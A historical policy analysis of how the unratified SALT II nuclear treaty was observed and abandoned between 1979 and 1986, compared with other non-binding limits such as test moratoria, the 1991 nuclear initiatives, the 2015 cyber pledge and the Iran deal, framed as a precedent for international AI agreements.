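# Unratified and Politically Binding Restraint: SALT II as a Model for International AI Agreements

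## What SALT II limited and how it was observed without ratification

SALT II was a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that capped the number of long-range nuclear weapons each side could have. It was named after the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, held from 1972 to 1979. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Neither country ratified it, so it never became law between them, but both kept to most of its numerical limits for about seven years. The case is relevant to artificial intelligence because a US president who wanted to exchange promises about AI with a rival government might be unable to get a treaty through the Senate, and would then have to rely on a promise that no legislature had approved.

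### Signature, ratification and political promises

Signing a treaty settles its text and shows an intention to join, but does not by itself put the treaty into effect. A state accepts a signed treaty as law by ratifying it, which in the United States requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. A treaty's obligations begin when it enters into force, and most treaties specify when that happens. Article XIX of SALT II, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, set entry into force for the day the two governments exchanged their instruments of ratification, which they never did.

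A politically binding commitment is a promise between governments that carries a political penalty if broken but creates no duty under international law. SALT II became such a commitment in stages. A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a limited legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States announced in 1981 that it would not ratify SALT II. Only a political obligation remained after that, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, a chronology by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The practice that followed was unratified restraint, which means keeping to the limits of a signed treaty that has not entered into force, or of one that has expired.

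### What the treaty counted

SALT II mainly limited delivery vehicles, the missile launchers and heavy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons between continents. These were the silos of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the launch tubes of missile submarines, and bombers such as the American B-52. The treaty did not cap the total number of warheads. Each side checked the other by national technical means, its own remote monitoring tools such as satellites and radar. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in port, but its images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

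By the 1970s both sides had multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The negotiators set lower ceilings for the launchers of such missiles and adopted a rule for counting them. Under the agreed statements in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, once a side had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it held.

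The ceilings sat one inside another. Each government also declared its own forces on the day of signature, and the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces both declarations. Added up by category, they come to these totals:

| Ceiling | What it covered | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 | All delivery vehicles | 2,283 | 2,504 |
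| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km | 1,049 | 752 |
| 1,200 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles, on land and in submarines | 1,046 | 752 |
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 608 |

Only the overall ceiling on delivery vehicles required cuts. Both sides were below all three MIRV limits, the Soviet Union well below them. Based on its own declaration, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 delivery vehicles to reach 2,250. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* puts the figure at roughly 270 and adds that American forces were already below the limits. The declared numbers support that claim for the 2,400 ceiling but not for 2,250, which the United States exceeded by 33.

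Under Article III, the ceiling was to fall to 2,250 on 1 January 1981. Article XI required each side to start dismantling its excess by that date and finish by 31 December 1981. Secondary sources disagree about when the ceiling was to fall. The Arms Control Association gives 1 January 1981, the Federation of American Scientists, in a narrative history of the treaty, gives the end of 1981, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives 1 January 1985. The 1985 date is a mistake, perhaps from confusion with the year the treaty was to end.

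SALT II also restricted the kinds of weapons each side could develop. Each could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM, and neither could build additional fixed ICBM launchers or deliberately hide its forces from the other's national technical means. Most of the later American charges of Soviet cheating on SALT II concerned rules like these rather than the numerical ceilings.

### From 1977 to 1986

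Before SALT II, the two governments already had some practice in observing arms limits that were not legally binding. The SALT I Interim Agreement, signed on 26 May 1972, froze missile launchers for five years. It held the United States to its existing 1,054 ICBM silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also capped submarine launch tubes but did not limit bombers or warheads. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that either side could add submarine launchers if it retired older missiles. The agreement expired in October 1977, before its successor was finished, and both governments said they would keep observing it.

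Carter sent SALT II to the Senate four days after signing it, and it met strong opposition. In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the debate, and the Senate never took the treaty up again. Carter announced that year that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement.

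Before taking office, Ronald Reagan called the treaty "fatally flawed", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy*. As president, he nonetheless kept to it. In May 1982, just before new talks on reducing strategic arms, he pledged that the United States would not undercut the SALT agreements so long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This became known as the no-undercut pledge, and it covered both the expired Interim Agreement and the unratified SALT II. The Soviet government again agreed to abide by SALT II.

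Reagan renewed the pledge on 10 June 1985 with stricter conditions. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 173*, which set out the new policy, he promised restraint only "to the extent that the Soviet Union exercises comparable restraint" and only if Moscow actively pursued reductions at the talks in Geneva. He would also decide case by case how to respond whenever a new American weapon was about to push the total over a limit. Observance continued after 31 December 1985, when the treaty would have expired even if both countries had ratified it.

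Reagan announced the end of the policy on 27 May 1986. In *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1986) declared that the United States would base its future forces on the Soviet threat and not on the SALT limits. He also ordered the Navy to dismantle two old submarines, which kept the country within the limits for six more months. On 28 November 1986, the United States exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 when the 131st B-52 modified to carry cruise missiles landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas.

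Strictly, the breach came a little earlier. Article VI counted a converted bomber from the moment it left the conversion plant. This one had rolled out of its hangar some days before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*, but the Pentagon did not treat it as deployed until it reached Carswell. The White House official Al Keel, who sent Reagan the plan for the deployment, conceded that the choice of moment was "somewhat arbitrary". Keel's paper is filed as *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, but Keel had crossed out John Poindexter's name as sender and written in his own. (NTI's chronology files the event under 1985, which is a slip.)

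About seven and a half years passed between signature and breach, so "a decade of observance" overstates the period by a third. The count gets near ten years only if it starts in October 1977, when the Interim Agreement expired and both sides said they would keep to it, and even then it is just over nine years across two agreements with different limits. If SALT II is used as a precedent for restraint after the legislative route has closed, the appropriate figure is the shortest one, a little under seven years from Carter's request of January 1980.

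### The record, limit by limit

Throughout the period, both sides stayed within the ceilings of 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs and 1,200 for MIRVed missiles on land and at sea combined. The Soviet Union still built up its forces substantially under these limits. By May 1986, according to Reagan, it was within a few launchers of each ceiling. It then had about a third more MIRVed ICBM launchers than in 1979, and the combined total had grown by well over half. Reagan said Soviet ballistic missile warheads increased from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 over the same years.

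Once a ceiling was nearly full, however, it became a constraint, because each new MIRVed launcher required the retirement of an old one. The Soviet Union made these retirements. In a spring 1986 memorandum that was otherwise severe on Soviet conduct, national security adviser Poindexter told Reagan that the Soviets had continued to dismantle MIRVed systems to compensate for new ones and had followed SALT procedures in doing so.

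The American figures are exact enough to check by arithmetic. In June 1979 the United States declared 1,046 MIRVed launchers, none of them on the new Trident submarines, which arrived later. Each Trident carried 24 launchers, the figure Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* gives for the USS Alaska, and each older Poseidon submarine carried 16. The Navy retired one Poseidon when the seventh Trident appeared in 1985 and two more when the eighth began sea trials in 1986. Adding 192 launchers for the eight Tridents and subtracting 48 for the three Poseidons gives 1,190, if the land-based force stayed at 550, as Reagan said the United States had planned. With 130 bombers carrying cruise missiles, the total reaches SALT II's limit of 1,320. Staying within the limit after adding a 131st bomber would have required retiring another system, and this time Reagan chose not to.

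Totals for dismantled weapons depend heavily on who was counting and from what date:

- The Christian Science Monitor, in June 1986, credited the Soviet Union with dismantling more than 1,000 land- and sea-based missiles and 14 Yankee-class submarines since the early 1970s. On the American side it listed eight Polaris submarines, one Poseidon, and the Titan missiles, whose retirement was due to finish in 1987.
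- An aide to Senator Dale Bumpers, who favored keeping to the treaty, gave the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* a count of more than 500 Soviet missiles and bombers against 48 American systems.

The Monitor's figures go back to SALT I, so not all of them count as observance of SALT II. In his 1985 directive, Reagan attributed the dismantling of Yankee submarines to the Interim Agreement and complained that the Soviets had already rebuilt one of them to carry cruise missiles. The aide's figure of 48 equals the number of launchers on three Poseidon submarines, so it probably leaves out the older American systems. Neither comparison shows that Moscow gave up ten times as much as Washington. The Soviet Union was also deploying new missiles quickly, so it had more old ones to remove.

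The overall ceiling is where the record is weakest. The Soviet Union never carried out the reduction to 2,250, nor even the smaller one to 2,400. The dismantling needed to reach 2,400 was to begin at entry into force, and the deadline of 1981 for reaching 2,250 stood in a treaty that neither side had ratified. The Soviet total simply stayed near 2,500:

- In June 1979 the Soviet government declared 2,504.
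- In August 1985 a Soviet arms negotiator wrote to American officials that the total had never exceeded 2,504. Gertz (1986), a press account of an American compliance report, set this claim beside the US government's own count of 2,522 to 2,544. (Gertz wrote "warheads", but the numbers only make sense as delivery vehicles.)
- In 1990 the Soviet defense ministry gave 2,484 and the United States said 2,580, according to NTI, which puts the American total that year at 1,985.

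Whether this amounted to observance depended on which number of launchers the Soviets were measured against, and American officials used different ones. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, from a conservative think tank, used 2,250 and found the Soviets at least 250 over. The official charge that The Christian Science Monitor listed in June 1986 used 2,400. At a White House meeting that March, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*, the arms control director, Kenneth Adelman, put the excess at "about two Poseidons worth", or 32 launchers. His figure makes sense only against 2,504, which gives a total of 2,536, within the range that Gertz reported. John Whitehead, standing in for the secretary of state, told the same meeting that the Soviets had shown restraint in their numerical levels.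 The Los Angeles Times wrote in November that the administration had never accused Moscow of having too many weapons, but the charge in the Monitor's list shows that it had.

In practice, the Soviet Union treated the overall limit as a promise not to exceed its existing level, although the text required a reduction. By that standard the limit held fairly well, since even the highest American count of Soviet forces, in 1990, was only 3 percent above what the Soviet Union had declared in 1979. After the American breach, the Soviet government said it would keep to the limits for the time being. According to NTI, at the end of 1989 the United States was 61 over the ceiling of 1,320, while the Soviet Union was still under every MIRV limit but above the overall limit of 2,250.

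## Why the restraint lasted until 1986 and why it ended

No law required either government to keep to the SALT II ceilings, so each needed its own reasons to do so. The American reasons are recorded in minutes and memoranda, declassified by the State Department, in which Ronald Reagan's advisers argued about "interim restraint", their name for the policy behind the no-undercut pledge. The evidence on Soviet reasons is less direct, consisting mainly of what the Soviet Union built and dismantled and what US intelligence expected it to do next.

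### What Reagan's advisers weighed

Reagan's 1982 pledge rested on three assumptions, which he listed in a 1985 directive published by the Office of the Historian. He thought mutual limits would help while negotiators worked on a better treaty. He hoped Soviet leaders would show equal restraint. And he judged that the policy would not harm American security as long as Congress and the administration kept up with Soviet advances. According to Attorney General Edwin Meese, the decision had depended on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who believed the country was better off with mutual restraint.

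Meese was speaking in June 1985, when the seventh Trident submarine was almost ready and the United States had to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine to stay within the limits. *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, in Foreign Relations of the United States, shows Reagan's advisers split over five options. Option A continued the policy with no real answer to Soviet violations. Option B continued it but asked Congress for extra defense money. Option C kept the policy but allowed declared exceptions. Options D and E both discarded the limits, and Option E replaced them with an independent American form of restraint.

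Secretary of State George Shultz wanted B if Congress would pay for it and otherwise C, with the Poseidon laid up so that the Navy could reactivate it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted a mixture of D and E, and CIA Director William Casey preferred E. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that keeping or removing the old missiles would make little difference to the outcome of a war and that the choice was largely political. The chiefs had already told Weinberger much the same. In *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Kelley)*, Kelley named two acceptable courses, continued restraint or independent restraint, and expected the first to have little effect on new weapons for two or three years. Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answer yet.

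A week later he chose to continue, and he had the submarine dismantled under the SALT procedures instead of laying it up. The best written argument for dismantling it came from Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff. *Memorandum From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff* warned that laying up the submarine would undermine a precise and easily verified procedure, and that the Soviets would then fudge their own dismantling. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, wrote "I agree" on the memo.

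The eighth Trident submarine reopened the argument in March 1986. *Memorandum From William Wright, Robert Linhard, and Sven Kraemer* set out three positions for a second meeting in April. The State Department wanted to scrap two Poseidon submarines on schedule. The Defense Department wanted to remove their fuel and preserve them for a year, at about $23 million each. The arms control agency wanted to scrap one Poseidon and five old Titan missiles, which would comply with SALT I but break SALT II. Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane, steered Reagan toward a compromise of scrapping both submarines immediately and breaking the limit in November, when the economic and military case for doing so would be better.

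### Who stood to lose more

Supporters of the limits said the Soviet Union was giving up more weapons than the United States. At the June 1985 meeting, Reagan asked how to explain that the Soviets had dismantled 755 systems and the Americans 294. Vessey answered that the United States had put multiple warheads on its missiles first, so the Soviets were now removing much older single-warhead ones. Weinberger added that future dismantling would fall far more heavily on the United States.

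Forecasts of the cuts required by continued observance of SALT II used units that suited the forecaster's argument. The Heritage Foundation expected that by 1991 the United States would have to remove between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads on MIRVed missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to remove 558 missiles, of which only 112 were MIRVed. A Poseidon missile carried about ten warheads, so if all the American cuts came from Poseidons, the United States would remove 132 to 224 missiles. The Soviet Union would then give up at least twice as many missiles in total, but the United States would give up more MIRVed ones. The Christian Science Monitor looked only as far as 1987 and concluded that the Soviets would have to dismantle more.

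The other half of the comparison was what each side could add if the limits went. Two official estimates appeared within weeks of each other. Dombey (1986), in *Forgoing SALT*, a Congressional Budget Office paper, worked out an upper bound for a Soviet buildup. The National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (1986) gave the intelligence agencies' view to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Together they give these approximate warhead totals:

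| Year | US, with limits | US, without | Soviet Union, with limits | Soviet Union, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 11,600 | 13,600 | 12,000 | 12,000–14,300 |
| 1996 | 13,700 | 14,200 | 14,000–15,300 | 16,000–21,100 |

The American figures are taken or derived from Dombey's. They assume that the United States kept old submarines and converted more bombers but bought nothing beyond existing plans. The top figure in each Soviet range is Dombey's, and the rest come from the National Intelligence Council. The two sources count slightly differently because Dombey left out weapons under repair. The last column for 1996 assumes a deliberate Soviet effort, which neither source predicted.

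Over four years, the United States could have added about as many warheads as the Soviet Union, for roughly $1.1 billion. A Soviet advantage would have appeared only in the 1990s. Matching the largest Soviet buildup would have taken 867 more MX missiles, at about $27 billion, or 36 more Trident submarines, at about $94 billion. Supporters of the limits therefore had a stronger case about the long run than about the next few years.

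### Whether the restraint cost anything

If both governments did only what they would have done anyway, their record proves little about whether a political promise can hold back a rival. A good deal of evidence supports this objection. Reagan noted in *National Security Decision Directive 227* (Foreign Relations of the United States) that the ceiling on MIRVed ICBM launchers was far above anything the United States had or planned in 1979. McFarlane wrote in spring 1985, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)*, that restraint may have been "fairly painless to date" because it had required removing only aging systems such as Titan missiles and Polaris submarines. The National Intelligence Council thought that Soviet warhead totals might differ little with or without SALT.

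The scrapping of the two Poseidon submarines in 1986 also supports the objection, because their reactor cores were exhausted and the Navy had long planned to retire them. The White House spokesman called the move "an economic-military decision", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Warns Soviets on SALT II Compliance*.

The submarine dismantled in 1985, the USS Sam Rayburn, is a better test. McFarlane's memo had described the Poseidons as functional and relatively modern, and Shultz had wanted to be able to return this one to service. By dismantling it, the United States gave up 16 missiles and about 160 warheads, or 1.5 percent of its total. This was a real but small sacrifice, and Vessey did not think it mattered much militarily.

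Soviet conduct is stronger evidence that the limits had some effect. Many of the weapons the Soviets retired were obsolete, but by 1986 they were also removing MIRVed missiles to make room for new ones. The National Intelligence Council judged that without the limits the Soviets would probably keep some of these older missiles, and would then exceed the MIRV ceilings in 1987 or 1988 through programs already under way. The ceilings were therefore making the Soviet Union retire usable weapons early. The record supports the modest claim that an unratified limit can make governments give up some useful weapons early. It offers no evidence that such a limit can stop a program a leader considers vital, because Reagan had ruled that out from the start.

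Critics also complained that only the United States was constrained. *SALT II*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Hamm and Green, 1985), called it a double standard that the Soviets kept more than 2,500 delivery vehicles while the United States, with about 1,900, had to scrap one of its most survivable weapons. Weinberger told the June 1985 meeting that the Soviets could add 7,000 warheads without breaking SALT, while the treaty barred the Midgetman, a planned small American missile.

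The critics were right about new types of missile, because the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25, a mobile missile that the United States considered a second new type and therefore forbidden. But the same rule had not yet stopped the United States from deploying a weapon, because the Midgetman was not due until the early 1990s. The critics were wrong about MIRVed launchers if the intelligence agencies' projection of what the Soviets would have kept without the limits was sound.

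### What held the policy up

The best-supported explanation for the policy's survival is that the ceilings were close to existing plans. This also fits the timing, since the policy caused little trouble while American forces were below the ceilings and became a yearly dispute once they reached them.

Rough parity between the American and Soviet arsenals made equal ceilings acceptable. That parity still held in 1986, so it cannot explain why the restraint ended. Dombey counted about 10,500 American and 10,100 Soviet warheads ready for use that year. The Soviets had about twice as many warheads that could destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, while more of the American force was on submarines and aircraft, which were harder to destroy in a first strike.

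Shultz and Matlock both argued for keeping the limits because they feared how quickly the Soviets could add weapons. Shultz pointed to their open production lines. Matlock thought they would exceed the limits just to make a political point if they could blame the United States. Casey replied that the limits hardly restrained them, since they could have 12,000 warheads by 1990 anyway. The Pentagon official Richard Perle later told Congress that dropping SALT would not fundamentally change the size of either force. The early evidence supported Casey and Perle, since the Soviet Union was still under every MIRV ceiling three years after the American breach. The fear was probably exaggerated, but it helped to sustain the policy in 1985.

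The evidence that military planners' interest in predictability sustained the restraint is weaker. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the Joint Chiefs backed compliance because the limits on Soviet forces mattered more than the violations. In their own papers, the chiefs were less enthusiastic. They could live with or without the limits, and Vessey's successor, Admiral William Crowe, advised in April 1986 that the military effect was too marginal to drive the decision. Their indifference left the choice to politicians. By November, the heads of the Navy and Air Force wanted to overhaul and keep the next submarines, and the policy of restraint lost its military support.

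Allied pressure prolonged the restraint. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, praised the policy in a letter to Reagan and advised continued restraint. Poindexter warned that breaking the limits without a strong military reason would make it much harder to win help from the allies and Congress. In November, allied pressure affected only the date of the breach. Weinberger passed on advice from the US ambassador to NATO to field the 131st bomber before 11 December, and Shultz said he would rather defend a decision already made than have the allies lobby over one still open.

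Talks on a successor had a similar effect. Both governments extended SALT I in 1977 while they negotiated SALT II, and Reagan made his pledge shortly before new talks began. But talks were also under way when he abandoned the pledge. He had met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in October 1986, and Shultz took the progress there as proof that the American strategy was working. Negotiations gave Reagan a reason to keep the old limits only as long as he thought doing so would help reach a new agreement.

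### How the policy ended

The treaty's end date passed on 31 December 1985 with no renewal. The restraint could have continued, since the two sides had kept to SALT I for years after it expired, but the lapse gave critics another argument. Hamm and Green had called the date "a natural juncture" at which to admit that the treaty had failed, and Reagan cited it when he ended the policy.

Reagan could also withdraw the pledge on his own authority. *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer* states that in 1977 the two governments deliberately worded their statements on SALT I differently, so that nobody could mistake them for a binding agreement. That wording made SALT I easy to drop in 1986. While preparing answers to likely questions about the SALT II decision, White House staff found some confusion over what it meant for SALT I. They proposed abandoning both, and Reagan agreed on the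 day of the announcement.

The pledge was conditional, and distrust over compliance made its end a matter of time. Reagan wanted the Soviets to correct their violations, reverse their buildup and negotiate seriously. In *Memorandum From the Vice President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*, Gregg and Watson told Vice President George Bush that a Soviet return to compliance would be "very difficult, if not impossible", partly because the SS-25 missile program was irreversible. They considered the American breach a foregone conclusion.

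The restraint ended when a new weapon reached one of the treaty's limits, as officials had expected. McFarlane's spring 1985 memo had listed the next Trident and the growing number of cruise-missile bombers as the points at which restraint would start to hurt. By November 1986 no submarine was near the end of its planned life, and retiring one normally took 15 months of preparation.

Yet staying within the limit would at first have required the United States to give up little. Poindexter had noted that it could retire one Minuteman III for each additional bomber. That missile carried three warheads, far fewer than the 160 lost with the Sam Rayburn. The United States would have had to retire more launchers over time, because Weinberger planned for 194 of these bombers, 64 more than the limit allowed. But retiring just four Poseidon submarines would have removed 64 launchers.

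*Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, the record of the final discussion in Foreign Relations of the United States, suggests that the administration lost the will to continue while it still had the means. Weinberger said the remaining submarines were a different type from those scrapped earlier, but the note-taker recorded that he was wrong. Al Keel, the acting national security adviser, pointed out that not overhauling them would save $150 million. Crowe conceded that the difference between the two groups would be hard to explain. But the Pentagon had not planned for further dismantling, so Weinberger could say it would take a year. Shultz, who had opposed any breach in April, now said "SALT is behind us," and Reagan said he had never liked it.

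### A standstill held and a reduction did not

The Soviet Union treated the overall ceiling as a standstill, a promise not to go beyond its present level. Dombey therefore used 2,504 delivery vehicles as the real Soviet limit, not the treaty's 2,250. The MIRV ceilings also became standstills once deployments reached them. American totals fell, but largely because the United States retired aging systems, so the decline is poor evidence that an unratified promise can produce cuts.

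The reductions were not made partly because the treaty that required them never entered into force. Another reason is that a reduction requires a government to destroy weapons without replacing them, while a standstill lets it replace old weapons with new ones.

Monitoring was a further difficulty when the administration studied replacements for SALT in autumn 1986. The simplest option was Reagan's new promise not to deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. The others included a cut of 5 percent and a one-time removal of 500 warheads by each side. Kraemer and Linhard sent the study to Poindexter (*Memorandum From Sven Kraemer and Robert Linhard*). In it, the CIA advised that Washington could define a delivery vehicle in a unilateral statement, because both sides already understood the term. Counting warheads would take some communication with Moscow,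 the CIA said, and reductions would take much more, because the two sides would have to agree on advance notice, methods of destruction and how long to leave the remains visible to satellites.

The Joint Chiefs certified every option as militarily sufficient. Weinberger still dismissed the reductions as "cosmetic", and the Soviet government had already rejected the simplest version that July, according to *National Security Decision Directive 236* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

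### Conditions to test on other agreements

Several things changed at once in 1986, so SALT II alone cannot show which condition was decisive. The table states each condition in a form that can be checked in another agreement, with a judgment of how well the SALT II record supports it.

| Restraint is likelier to last when | It is brittle when | Support from SALT II |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling leaves room for what each side already plans | A planned system will hit the ceiling on a foreseeable date | Strong |
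| Each side has obsolete systems to trade for new ones | Only systems with useful life remain to trade | Strong |
| The promise is a standstill | The promise requires net cuts | Strong |
| Military leaders accept the limit or are indifferent to it | They want to keep what the limit would remove | Moderate |
| Leaders believe the rival could expand faster than they could | They believe the rival will build the same forces anyway | Moderate; officials disagreed |
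| Each side can put right what the other complains about | The main complaint concerns something irreversible | Moderate |
| Ending the restraint requires a new decision by several people | The end date has passed and one leader can withdraw | Moderate |
| Allies and negotiators need the limit | Talks seem to be progressing without it | Moderate for delaying a breach, weak for preventing one |
| The two sides are roughly equal | One side is clearly behind and wants to catch up | Weak; parity outlasted the restraint |

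## How other unratified and non-binding limits have fared

SALT II lasted longer than some limits that rival governments have kept without a binding treaty, but not as long as others. A moratorium on nuclear tests lasted less than three years, while an unratified cap on the size of such tests held for more than fourteen and then became legally binding. Other cases differ from SALT II in features such as how visible a violation was and whether the promise required cuts. The closest recent parallel is New START, a nuclear treaty whose limits Russia has promised to keep since 2023 without accepting a legal duty to do so.

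### Two limits on nuclear testing

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped too. The pause would start on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The three governments announced their intentions separately and never signed a joint text. The Soviet Union fired two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, promising only to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did, and the pause continued for another 20 months.

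Large explosions in the atmosphere left radioactive debris that the other side could detect, but small underground ones were much harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States itself ran experiments that came close to being weapons tests. In 1960 and 1961 Los Alamos, its main weapons laboratory, carried out 35 experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. Officials decided that these did not count as weapons tests, and the laboratory did not publish an account of them until 1987.

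The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, citing the crisis over Berlin and France's first nuclear tests. It fired the first shot on 1 September and more than 50 by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, while the Geneva talks were still officially under way. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The moratorium had held for 34 months. The breach was obvious when it came, but the West had no warning of the preparations, and President John Kennedy said afterwards that the United States would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium".

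The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did much better. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, and it limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Neither country had ratified it by then, but both said they would observe the limit.

Each government estimated the size of the other's tests from seismic waves. American estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, and for years they were too high because the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, reviewed the dispute in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) and found the Soviet record consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

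Under the treaty, the two governments would exchange geological data only after ratification. The data would have settled much of this argument, so the delay in ratifying prolonged the distrust that was used to justify the delay. In 1988 the governments got around this by each measuring a test at the other's site. They then agreed on new verification rules, the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it entered into force in December 1990.

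The 150-kiloton limit probably lasted because it restricted little. Weapons designers could do most of their work below it, and the United States had fired several larger tests in the months before it began. Like SALT II, the treaty was signed but unratified. Unlike with SALT II, no planned weapon was going to exceed the limit on a known date, and the main complaint turned out to be a measurement problem that the two sides could fix together.

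### Tactical weapons withdrawn without a treaty

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are the main exception to the finding that unratified promises produce standstills rather than cuts. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea) from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The leaders made parallel statements, with no agreed text and no inspections.

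The United States had brought the weapons home by mid-1992 and dismantled the last of its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. Russia also made very large reductions. Outsiders could verify so little that their estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 weapons to more than 20,000. Recent estimates for Russia are 2,000 or fewer.

Both governments had reasons to make these cuts whatever the other did. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and leaders on both sides feared losing control of small, portable weapons spread across its republics. The American army had little use for nuclear shells in Germany after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Bush's announcement made it easier for Gorbachev to act quickly, but neither military had to give up something it valued.

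The weakness of the arrangement appeared in 2004, when a State Department official, Stephen Rademaker, said that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges, and the Russian foreign ministry replied that they were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The two countries had no procedure for settling the question, and neither has formally withdrawn. The dispute still matters. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the US undersecretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticized New START for leaving them out.

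### The pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise was a political commitment without legal force. It allowed ordinary espionage, so whether an intrusion broke the promise depended on its purpose, which investigators can rarely observe directly. Private security companies did most of the public monitoring, using traces that hackers left on their clients' networks.

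*Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, gives the best-known count. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of networks on which FireEye saw these groups active fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than five in May 2016. Less encouragingly, a rival company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement.

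FireEye's numbers do not show that the pledge caused the fall. The decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge and soon after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit. The count would also have fallen if hackers had concealed their intrusions better. The most likely explanation is that American pressure and Xi's reforms produced most of the change, and that the pledge made the change easier for Xi to accept publicly.

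Nobody announced the end of this commitment, and its end is hard to date. In 2016, American officials still spoke of reduced Chinese hacking. In November 2018, during a trade war between the two countries, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that Chinese hacking had gone "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The commitment therefore lasted two or three years at most. China never admitted a violation, and the Obama–Xi text included no agreed way for the United States to prove one.

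### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal of July 2015, shows that a politically binding promise can be very precise. Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material and to run about 5,000 of its oldest type of centrifuge at its main plant. In return, it received sanctions relief. The State Department told Congress that the deal was "not a signed document" and consisted of political commitments, although the UN Security Council endorsed it in a resolution.

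Before sanctions relief began in January 2016, Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges and shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. So a promise without ratification can also produce reductions when the other side offers something in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited the sites and reported every quarter. They found that Iran kept to the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016.

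Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, less than 28 months after its limits took effect. He objected to its terms because some limits would expire and it did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region. Better compliance by Iran could not have met these objections. Iran stayed within the limits for more than a year after the American withdrawal, then passed the 300-kilogram ceiling on enriched uranium in July 2019 and exceeded the other limits in stages. European governments wanted to save the deal but could not replace the business Iran lost to American sanctions.

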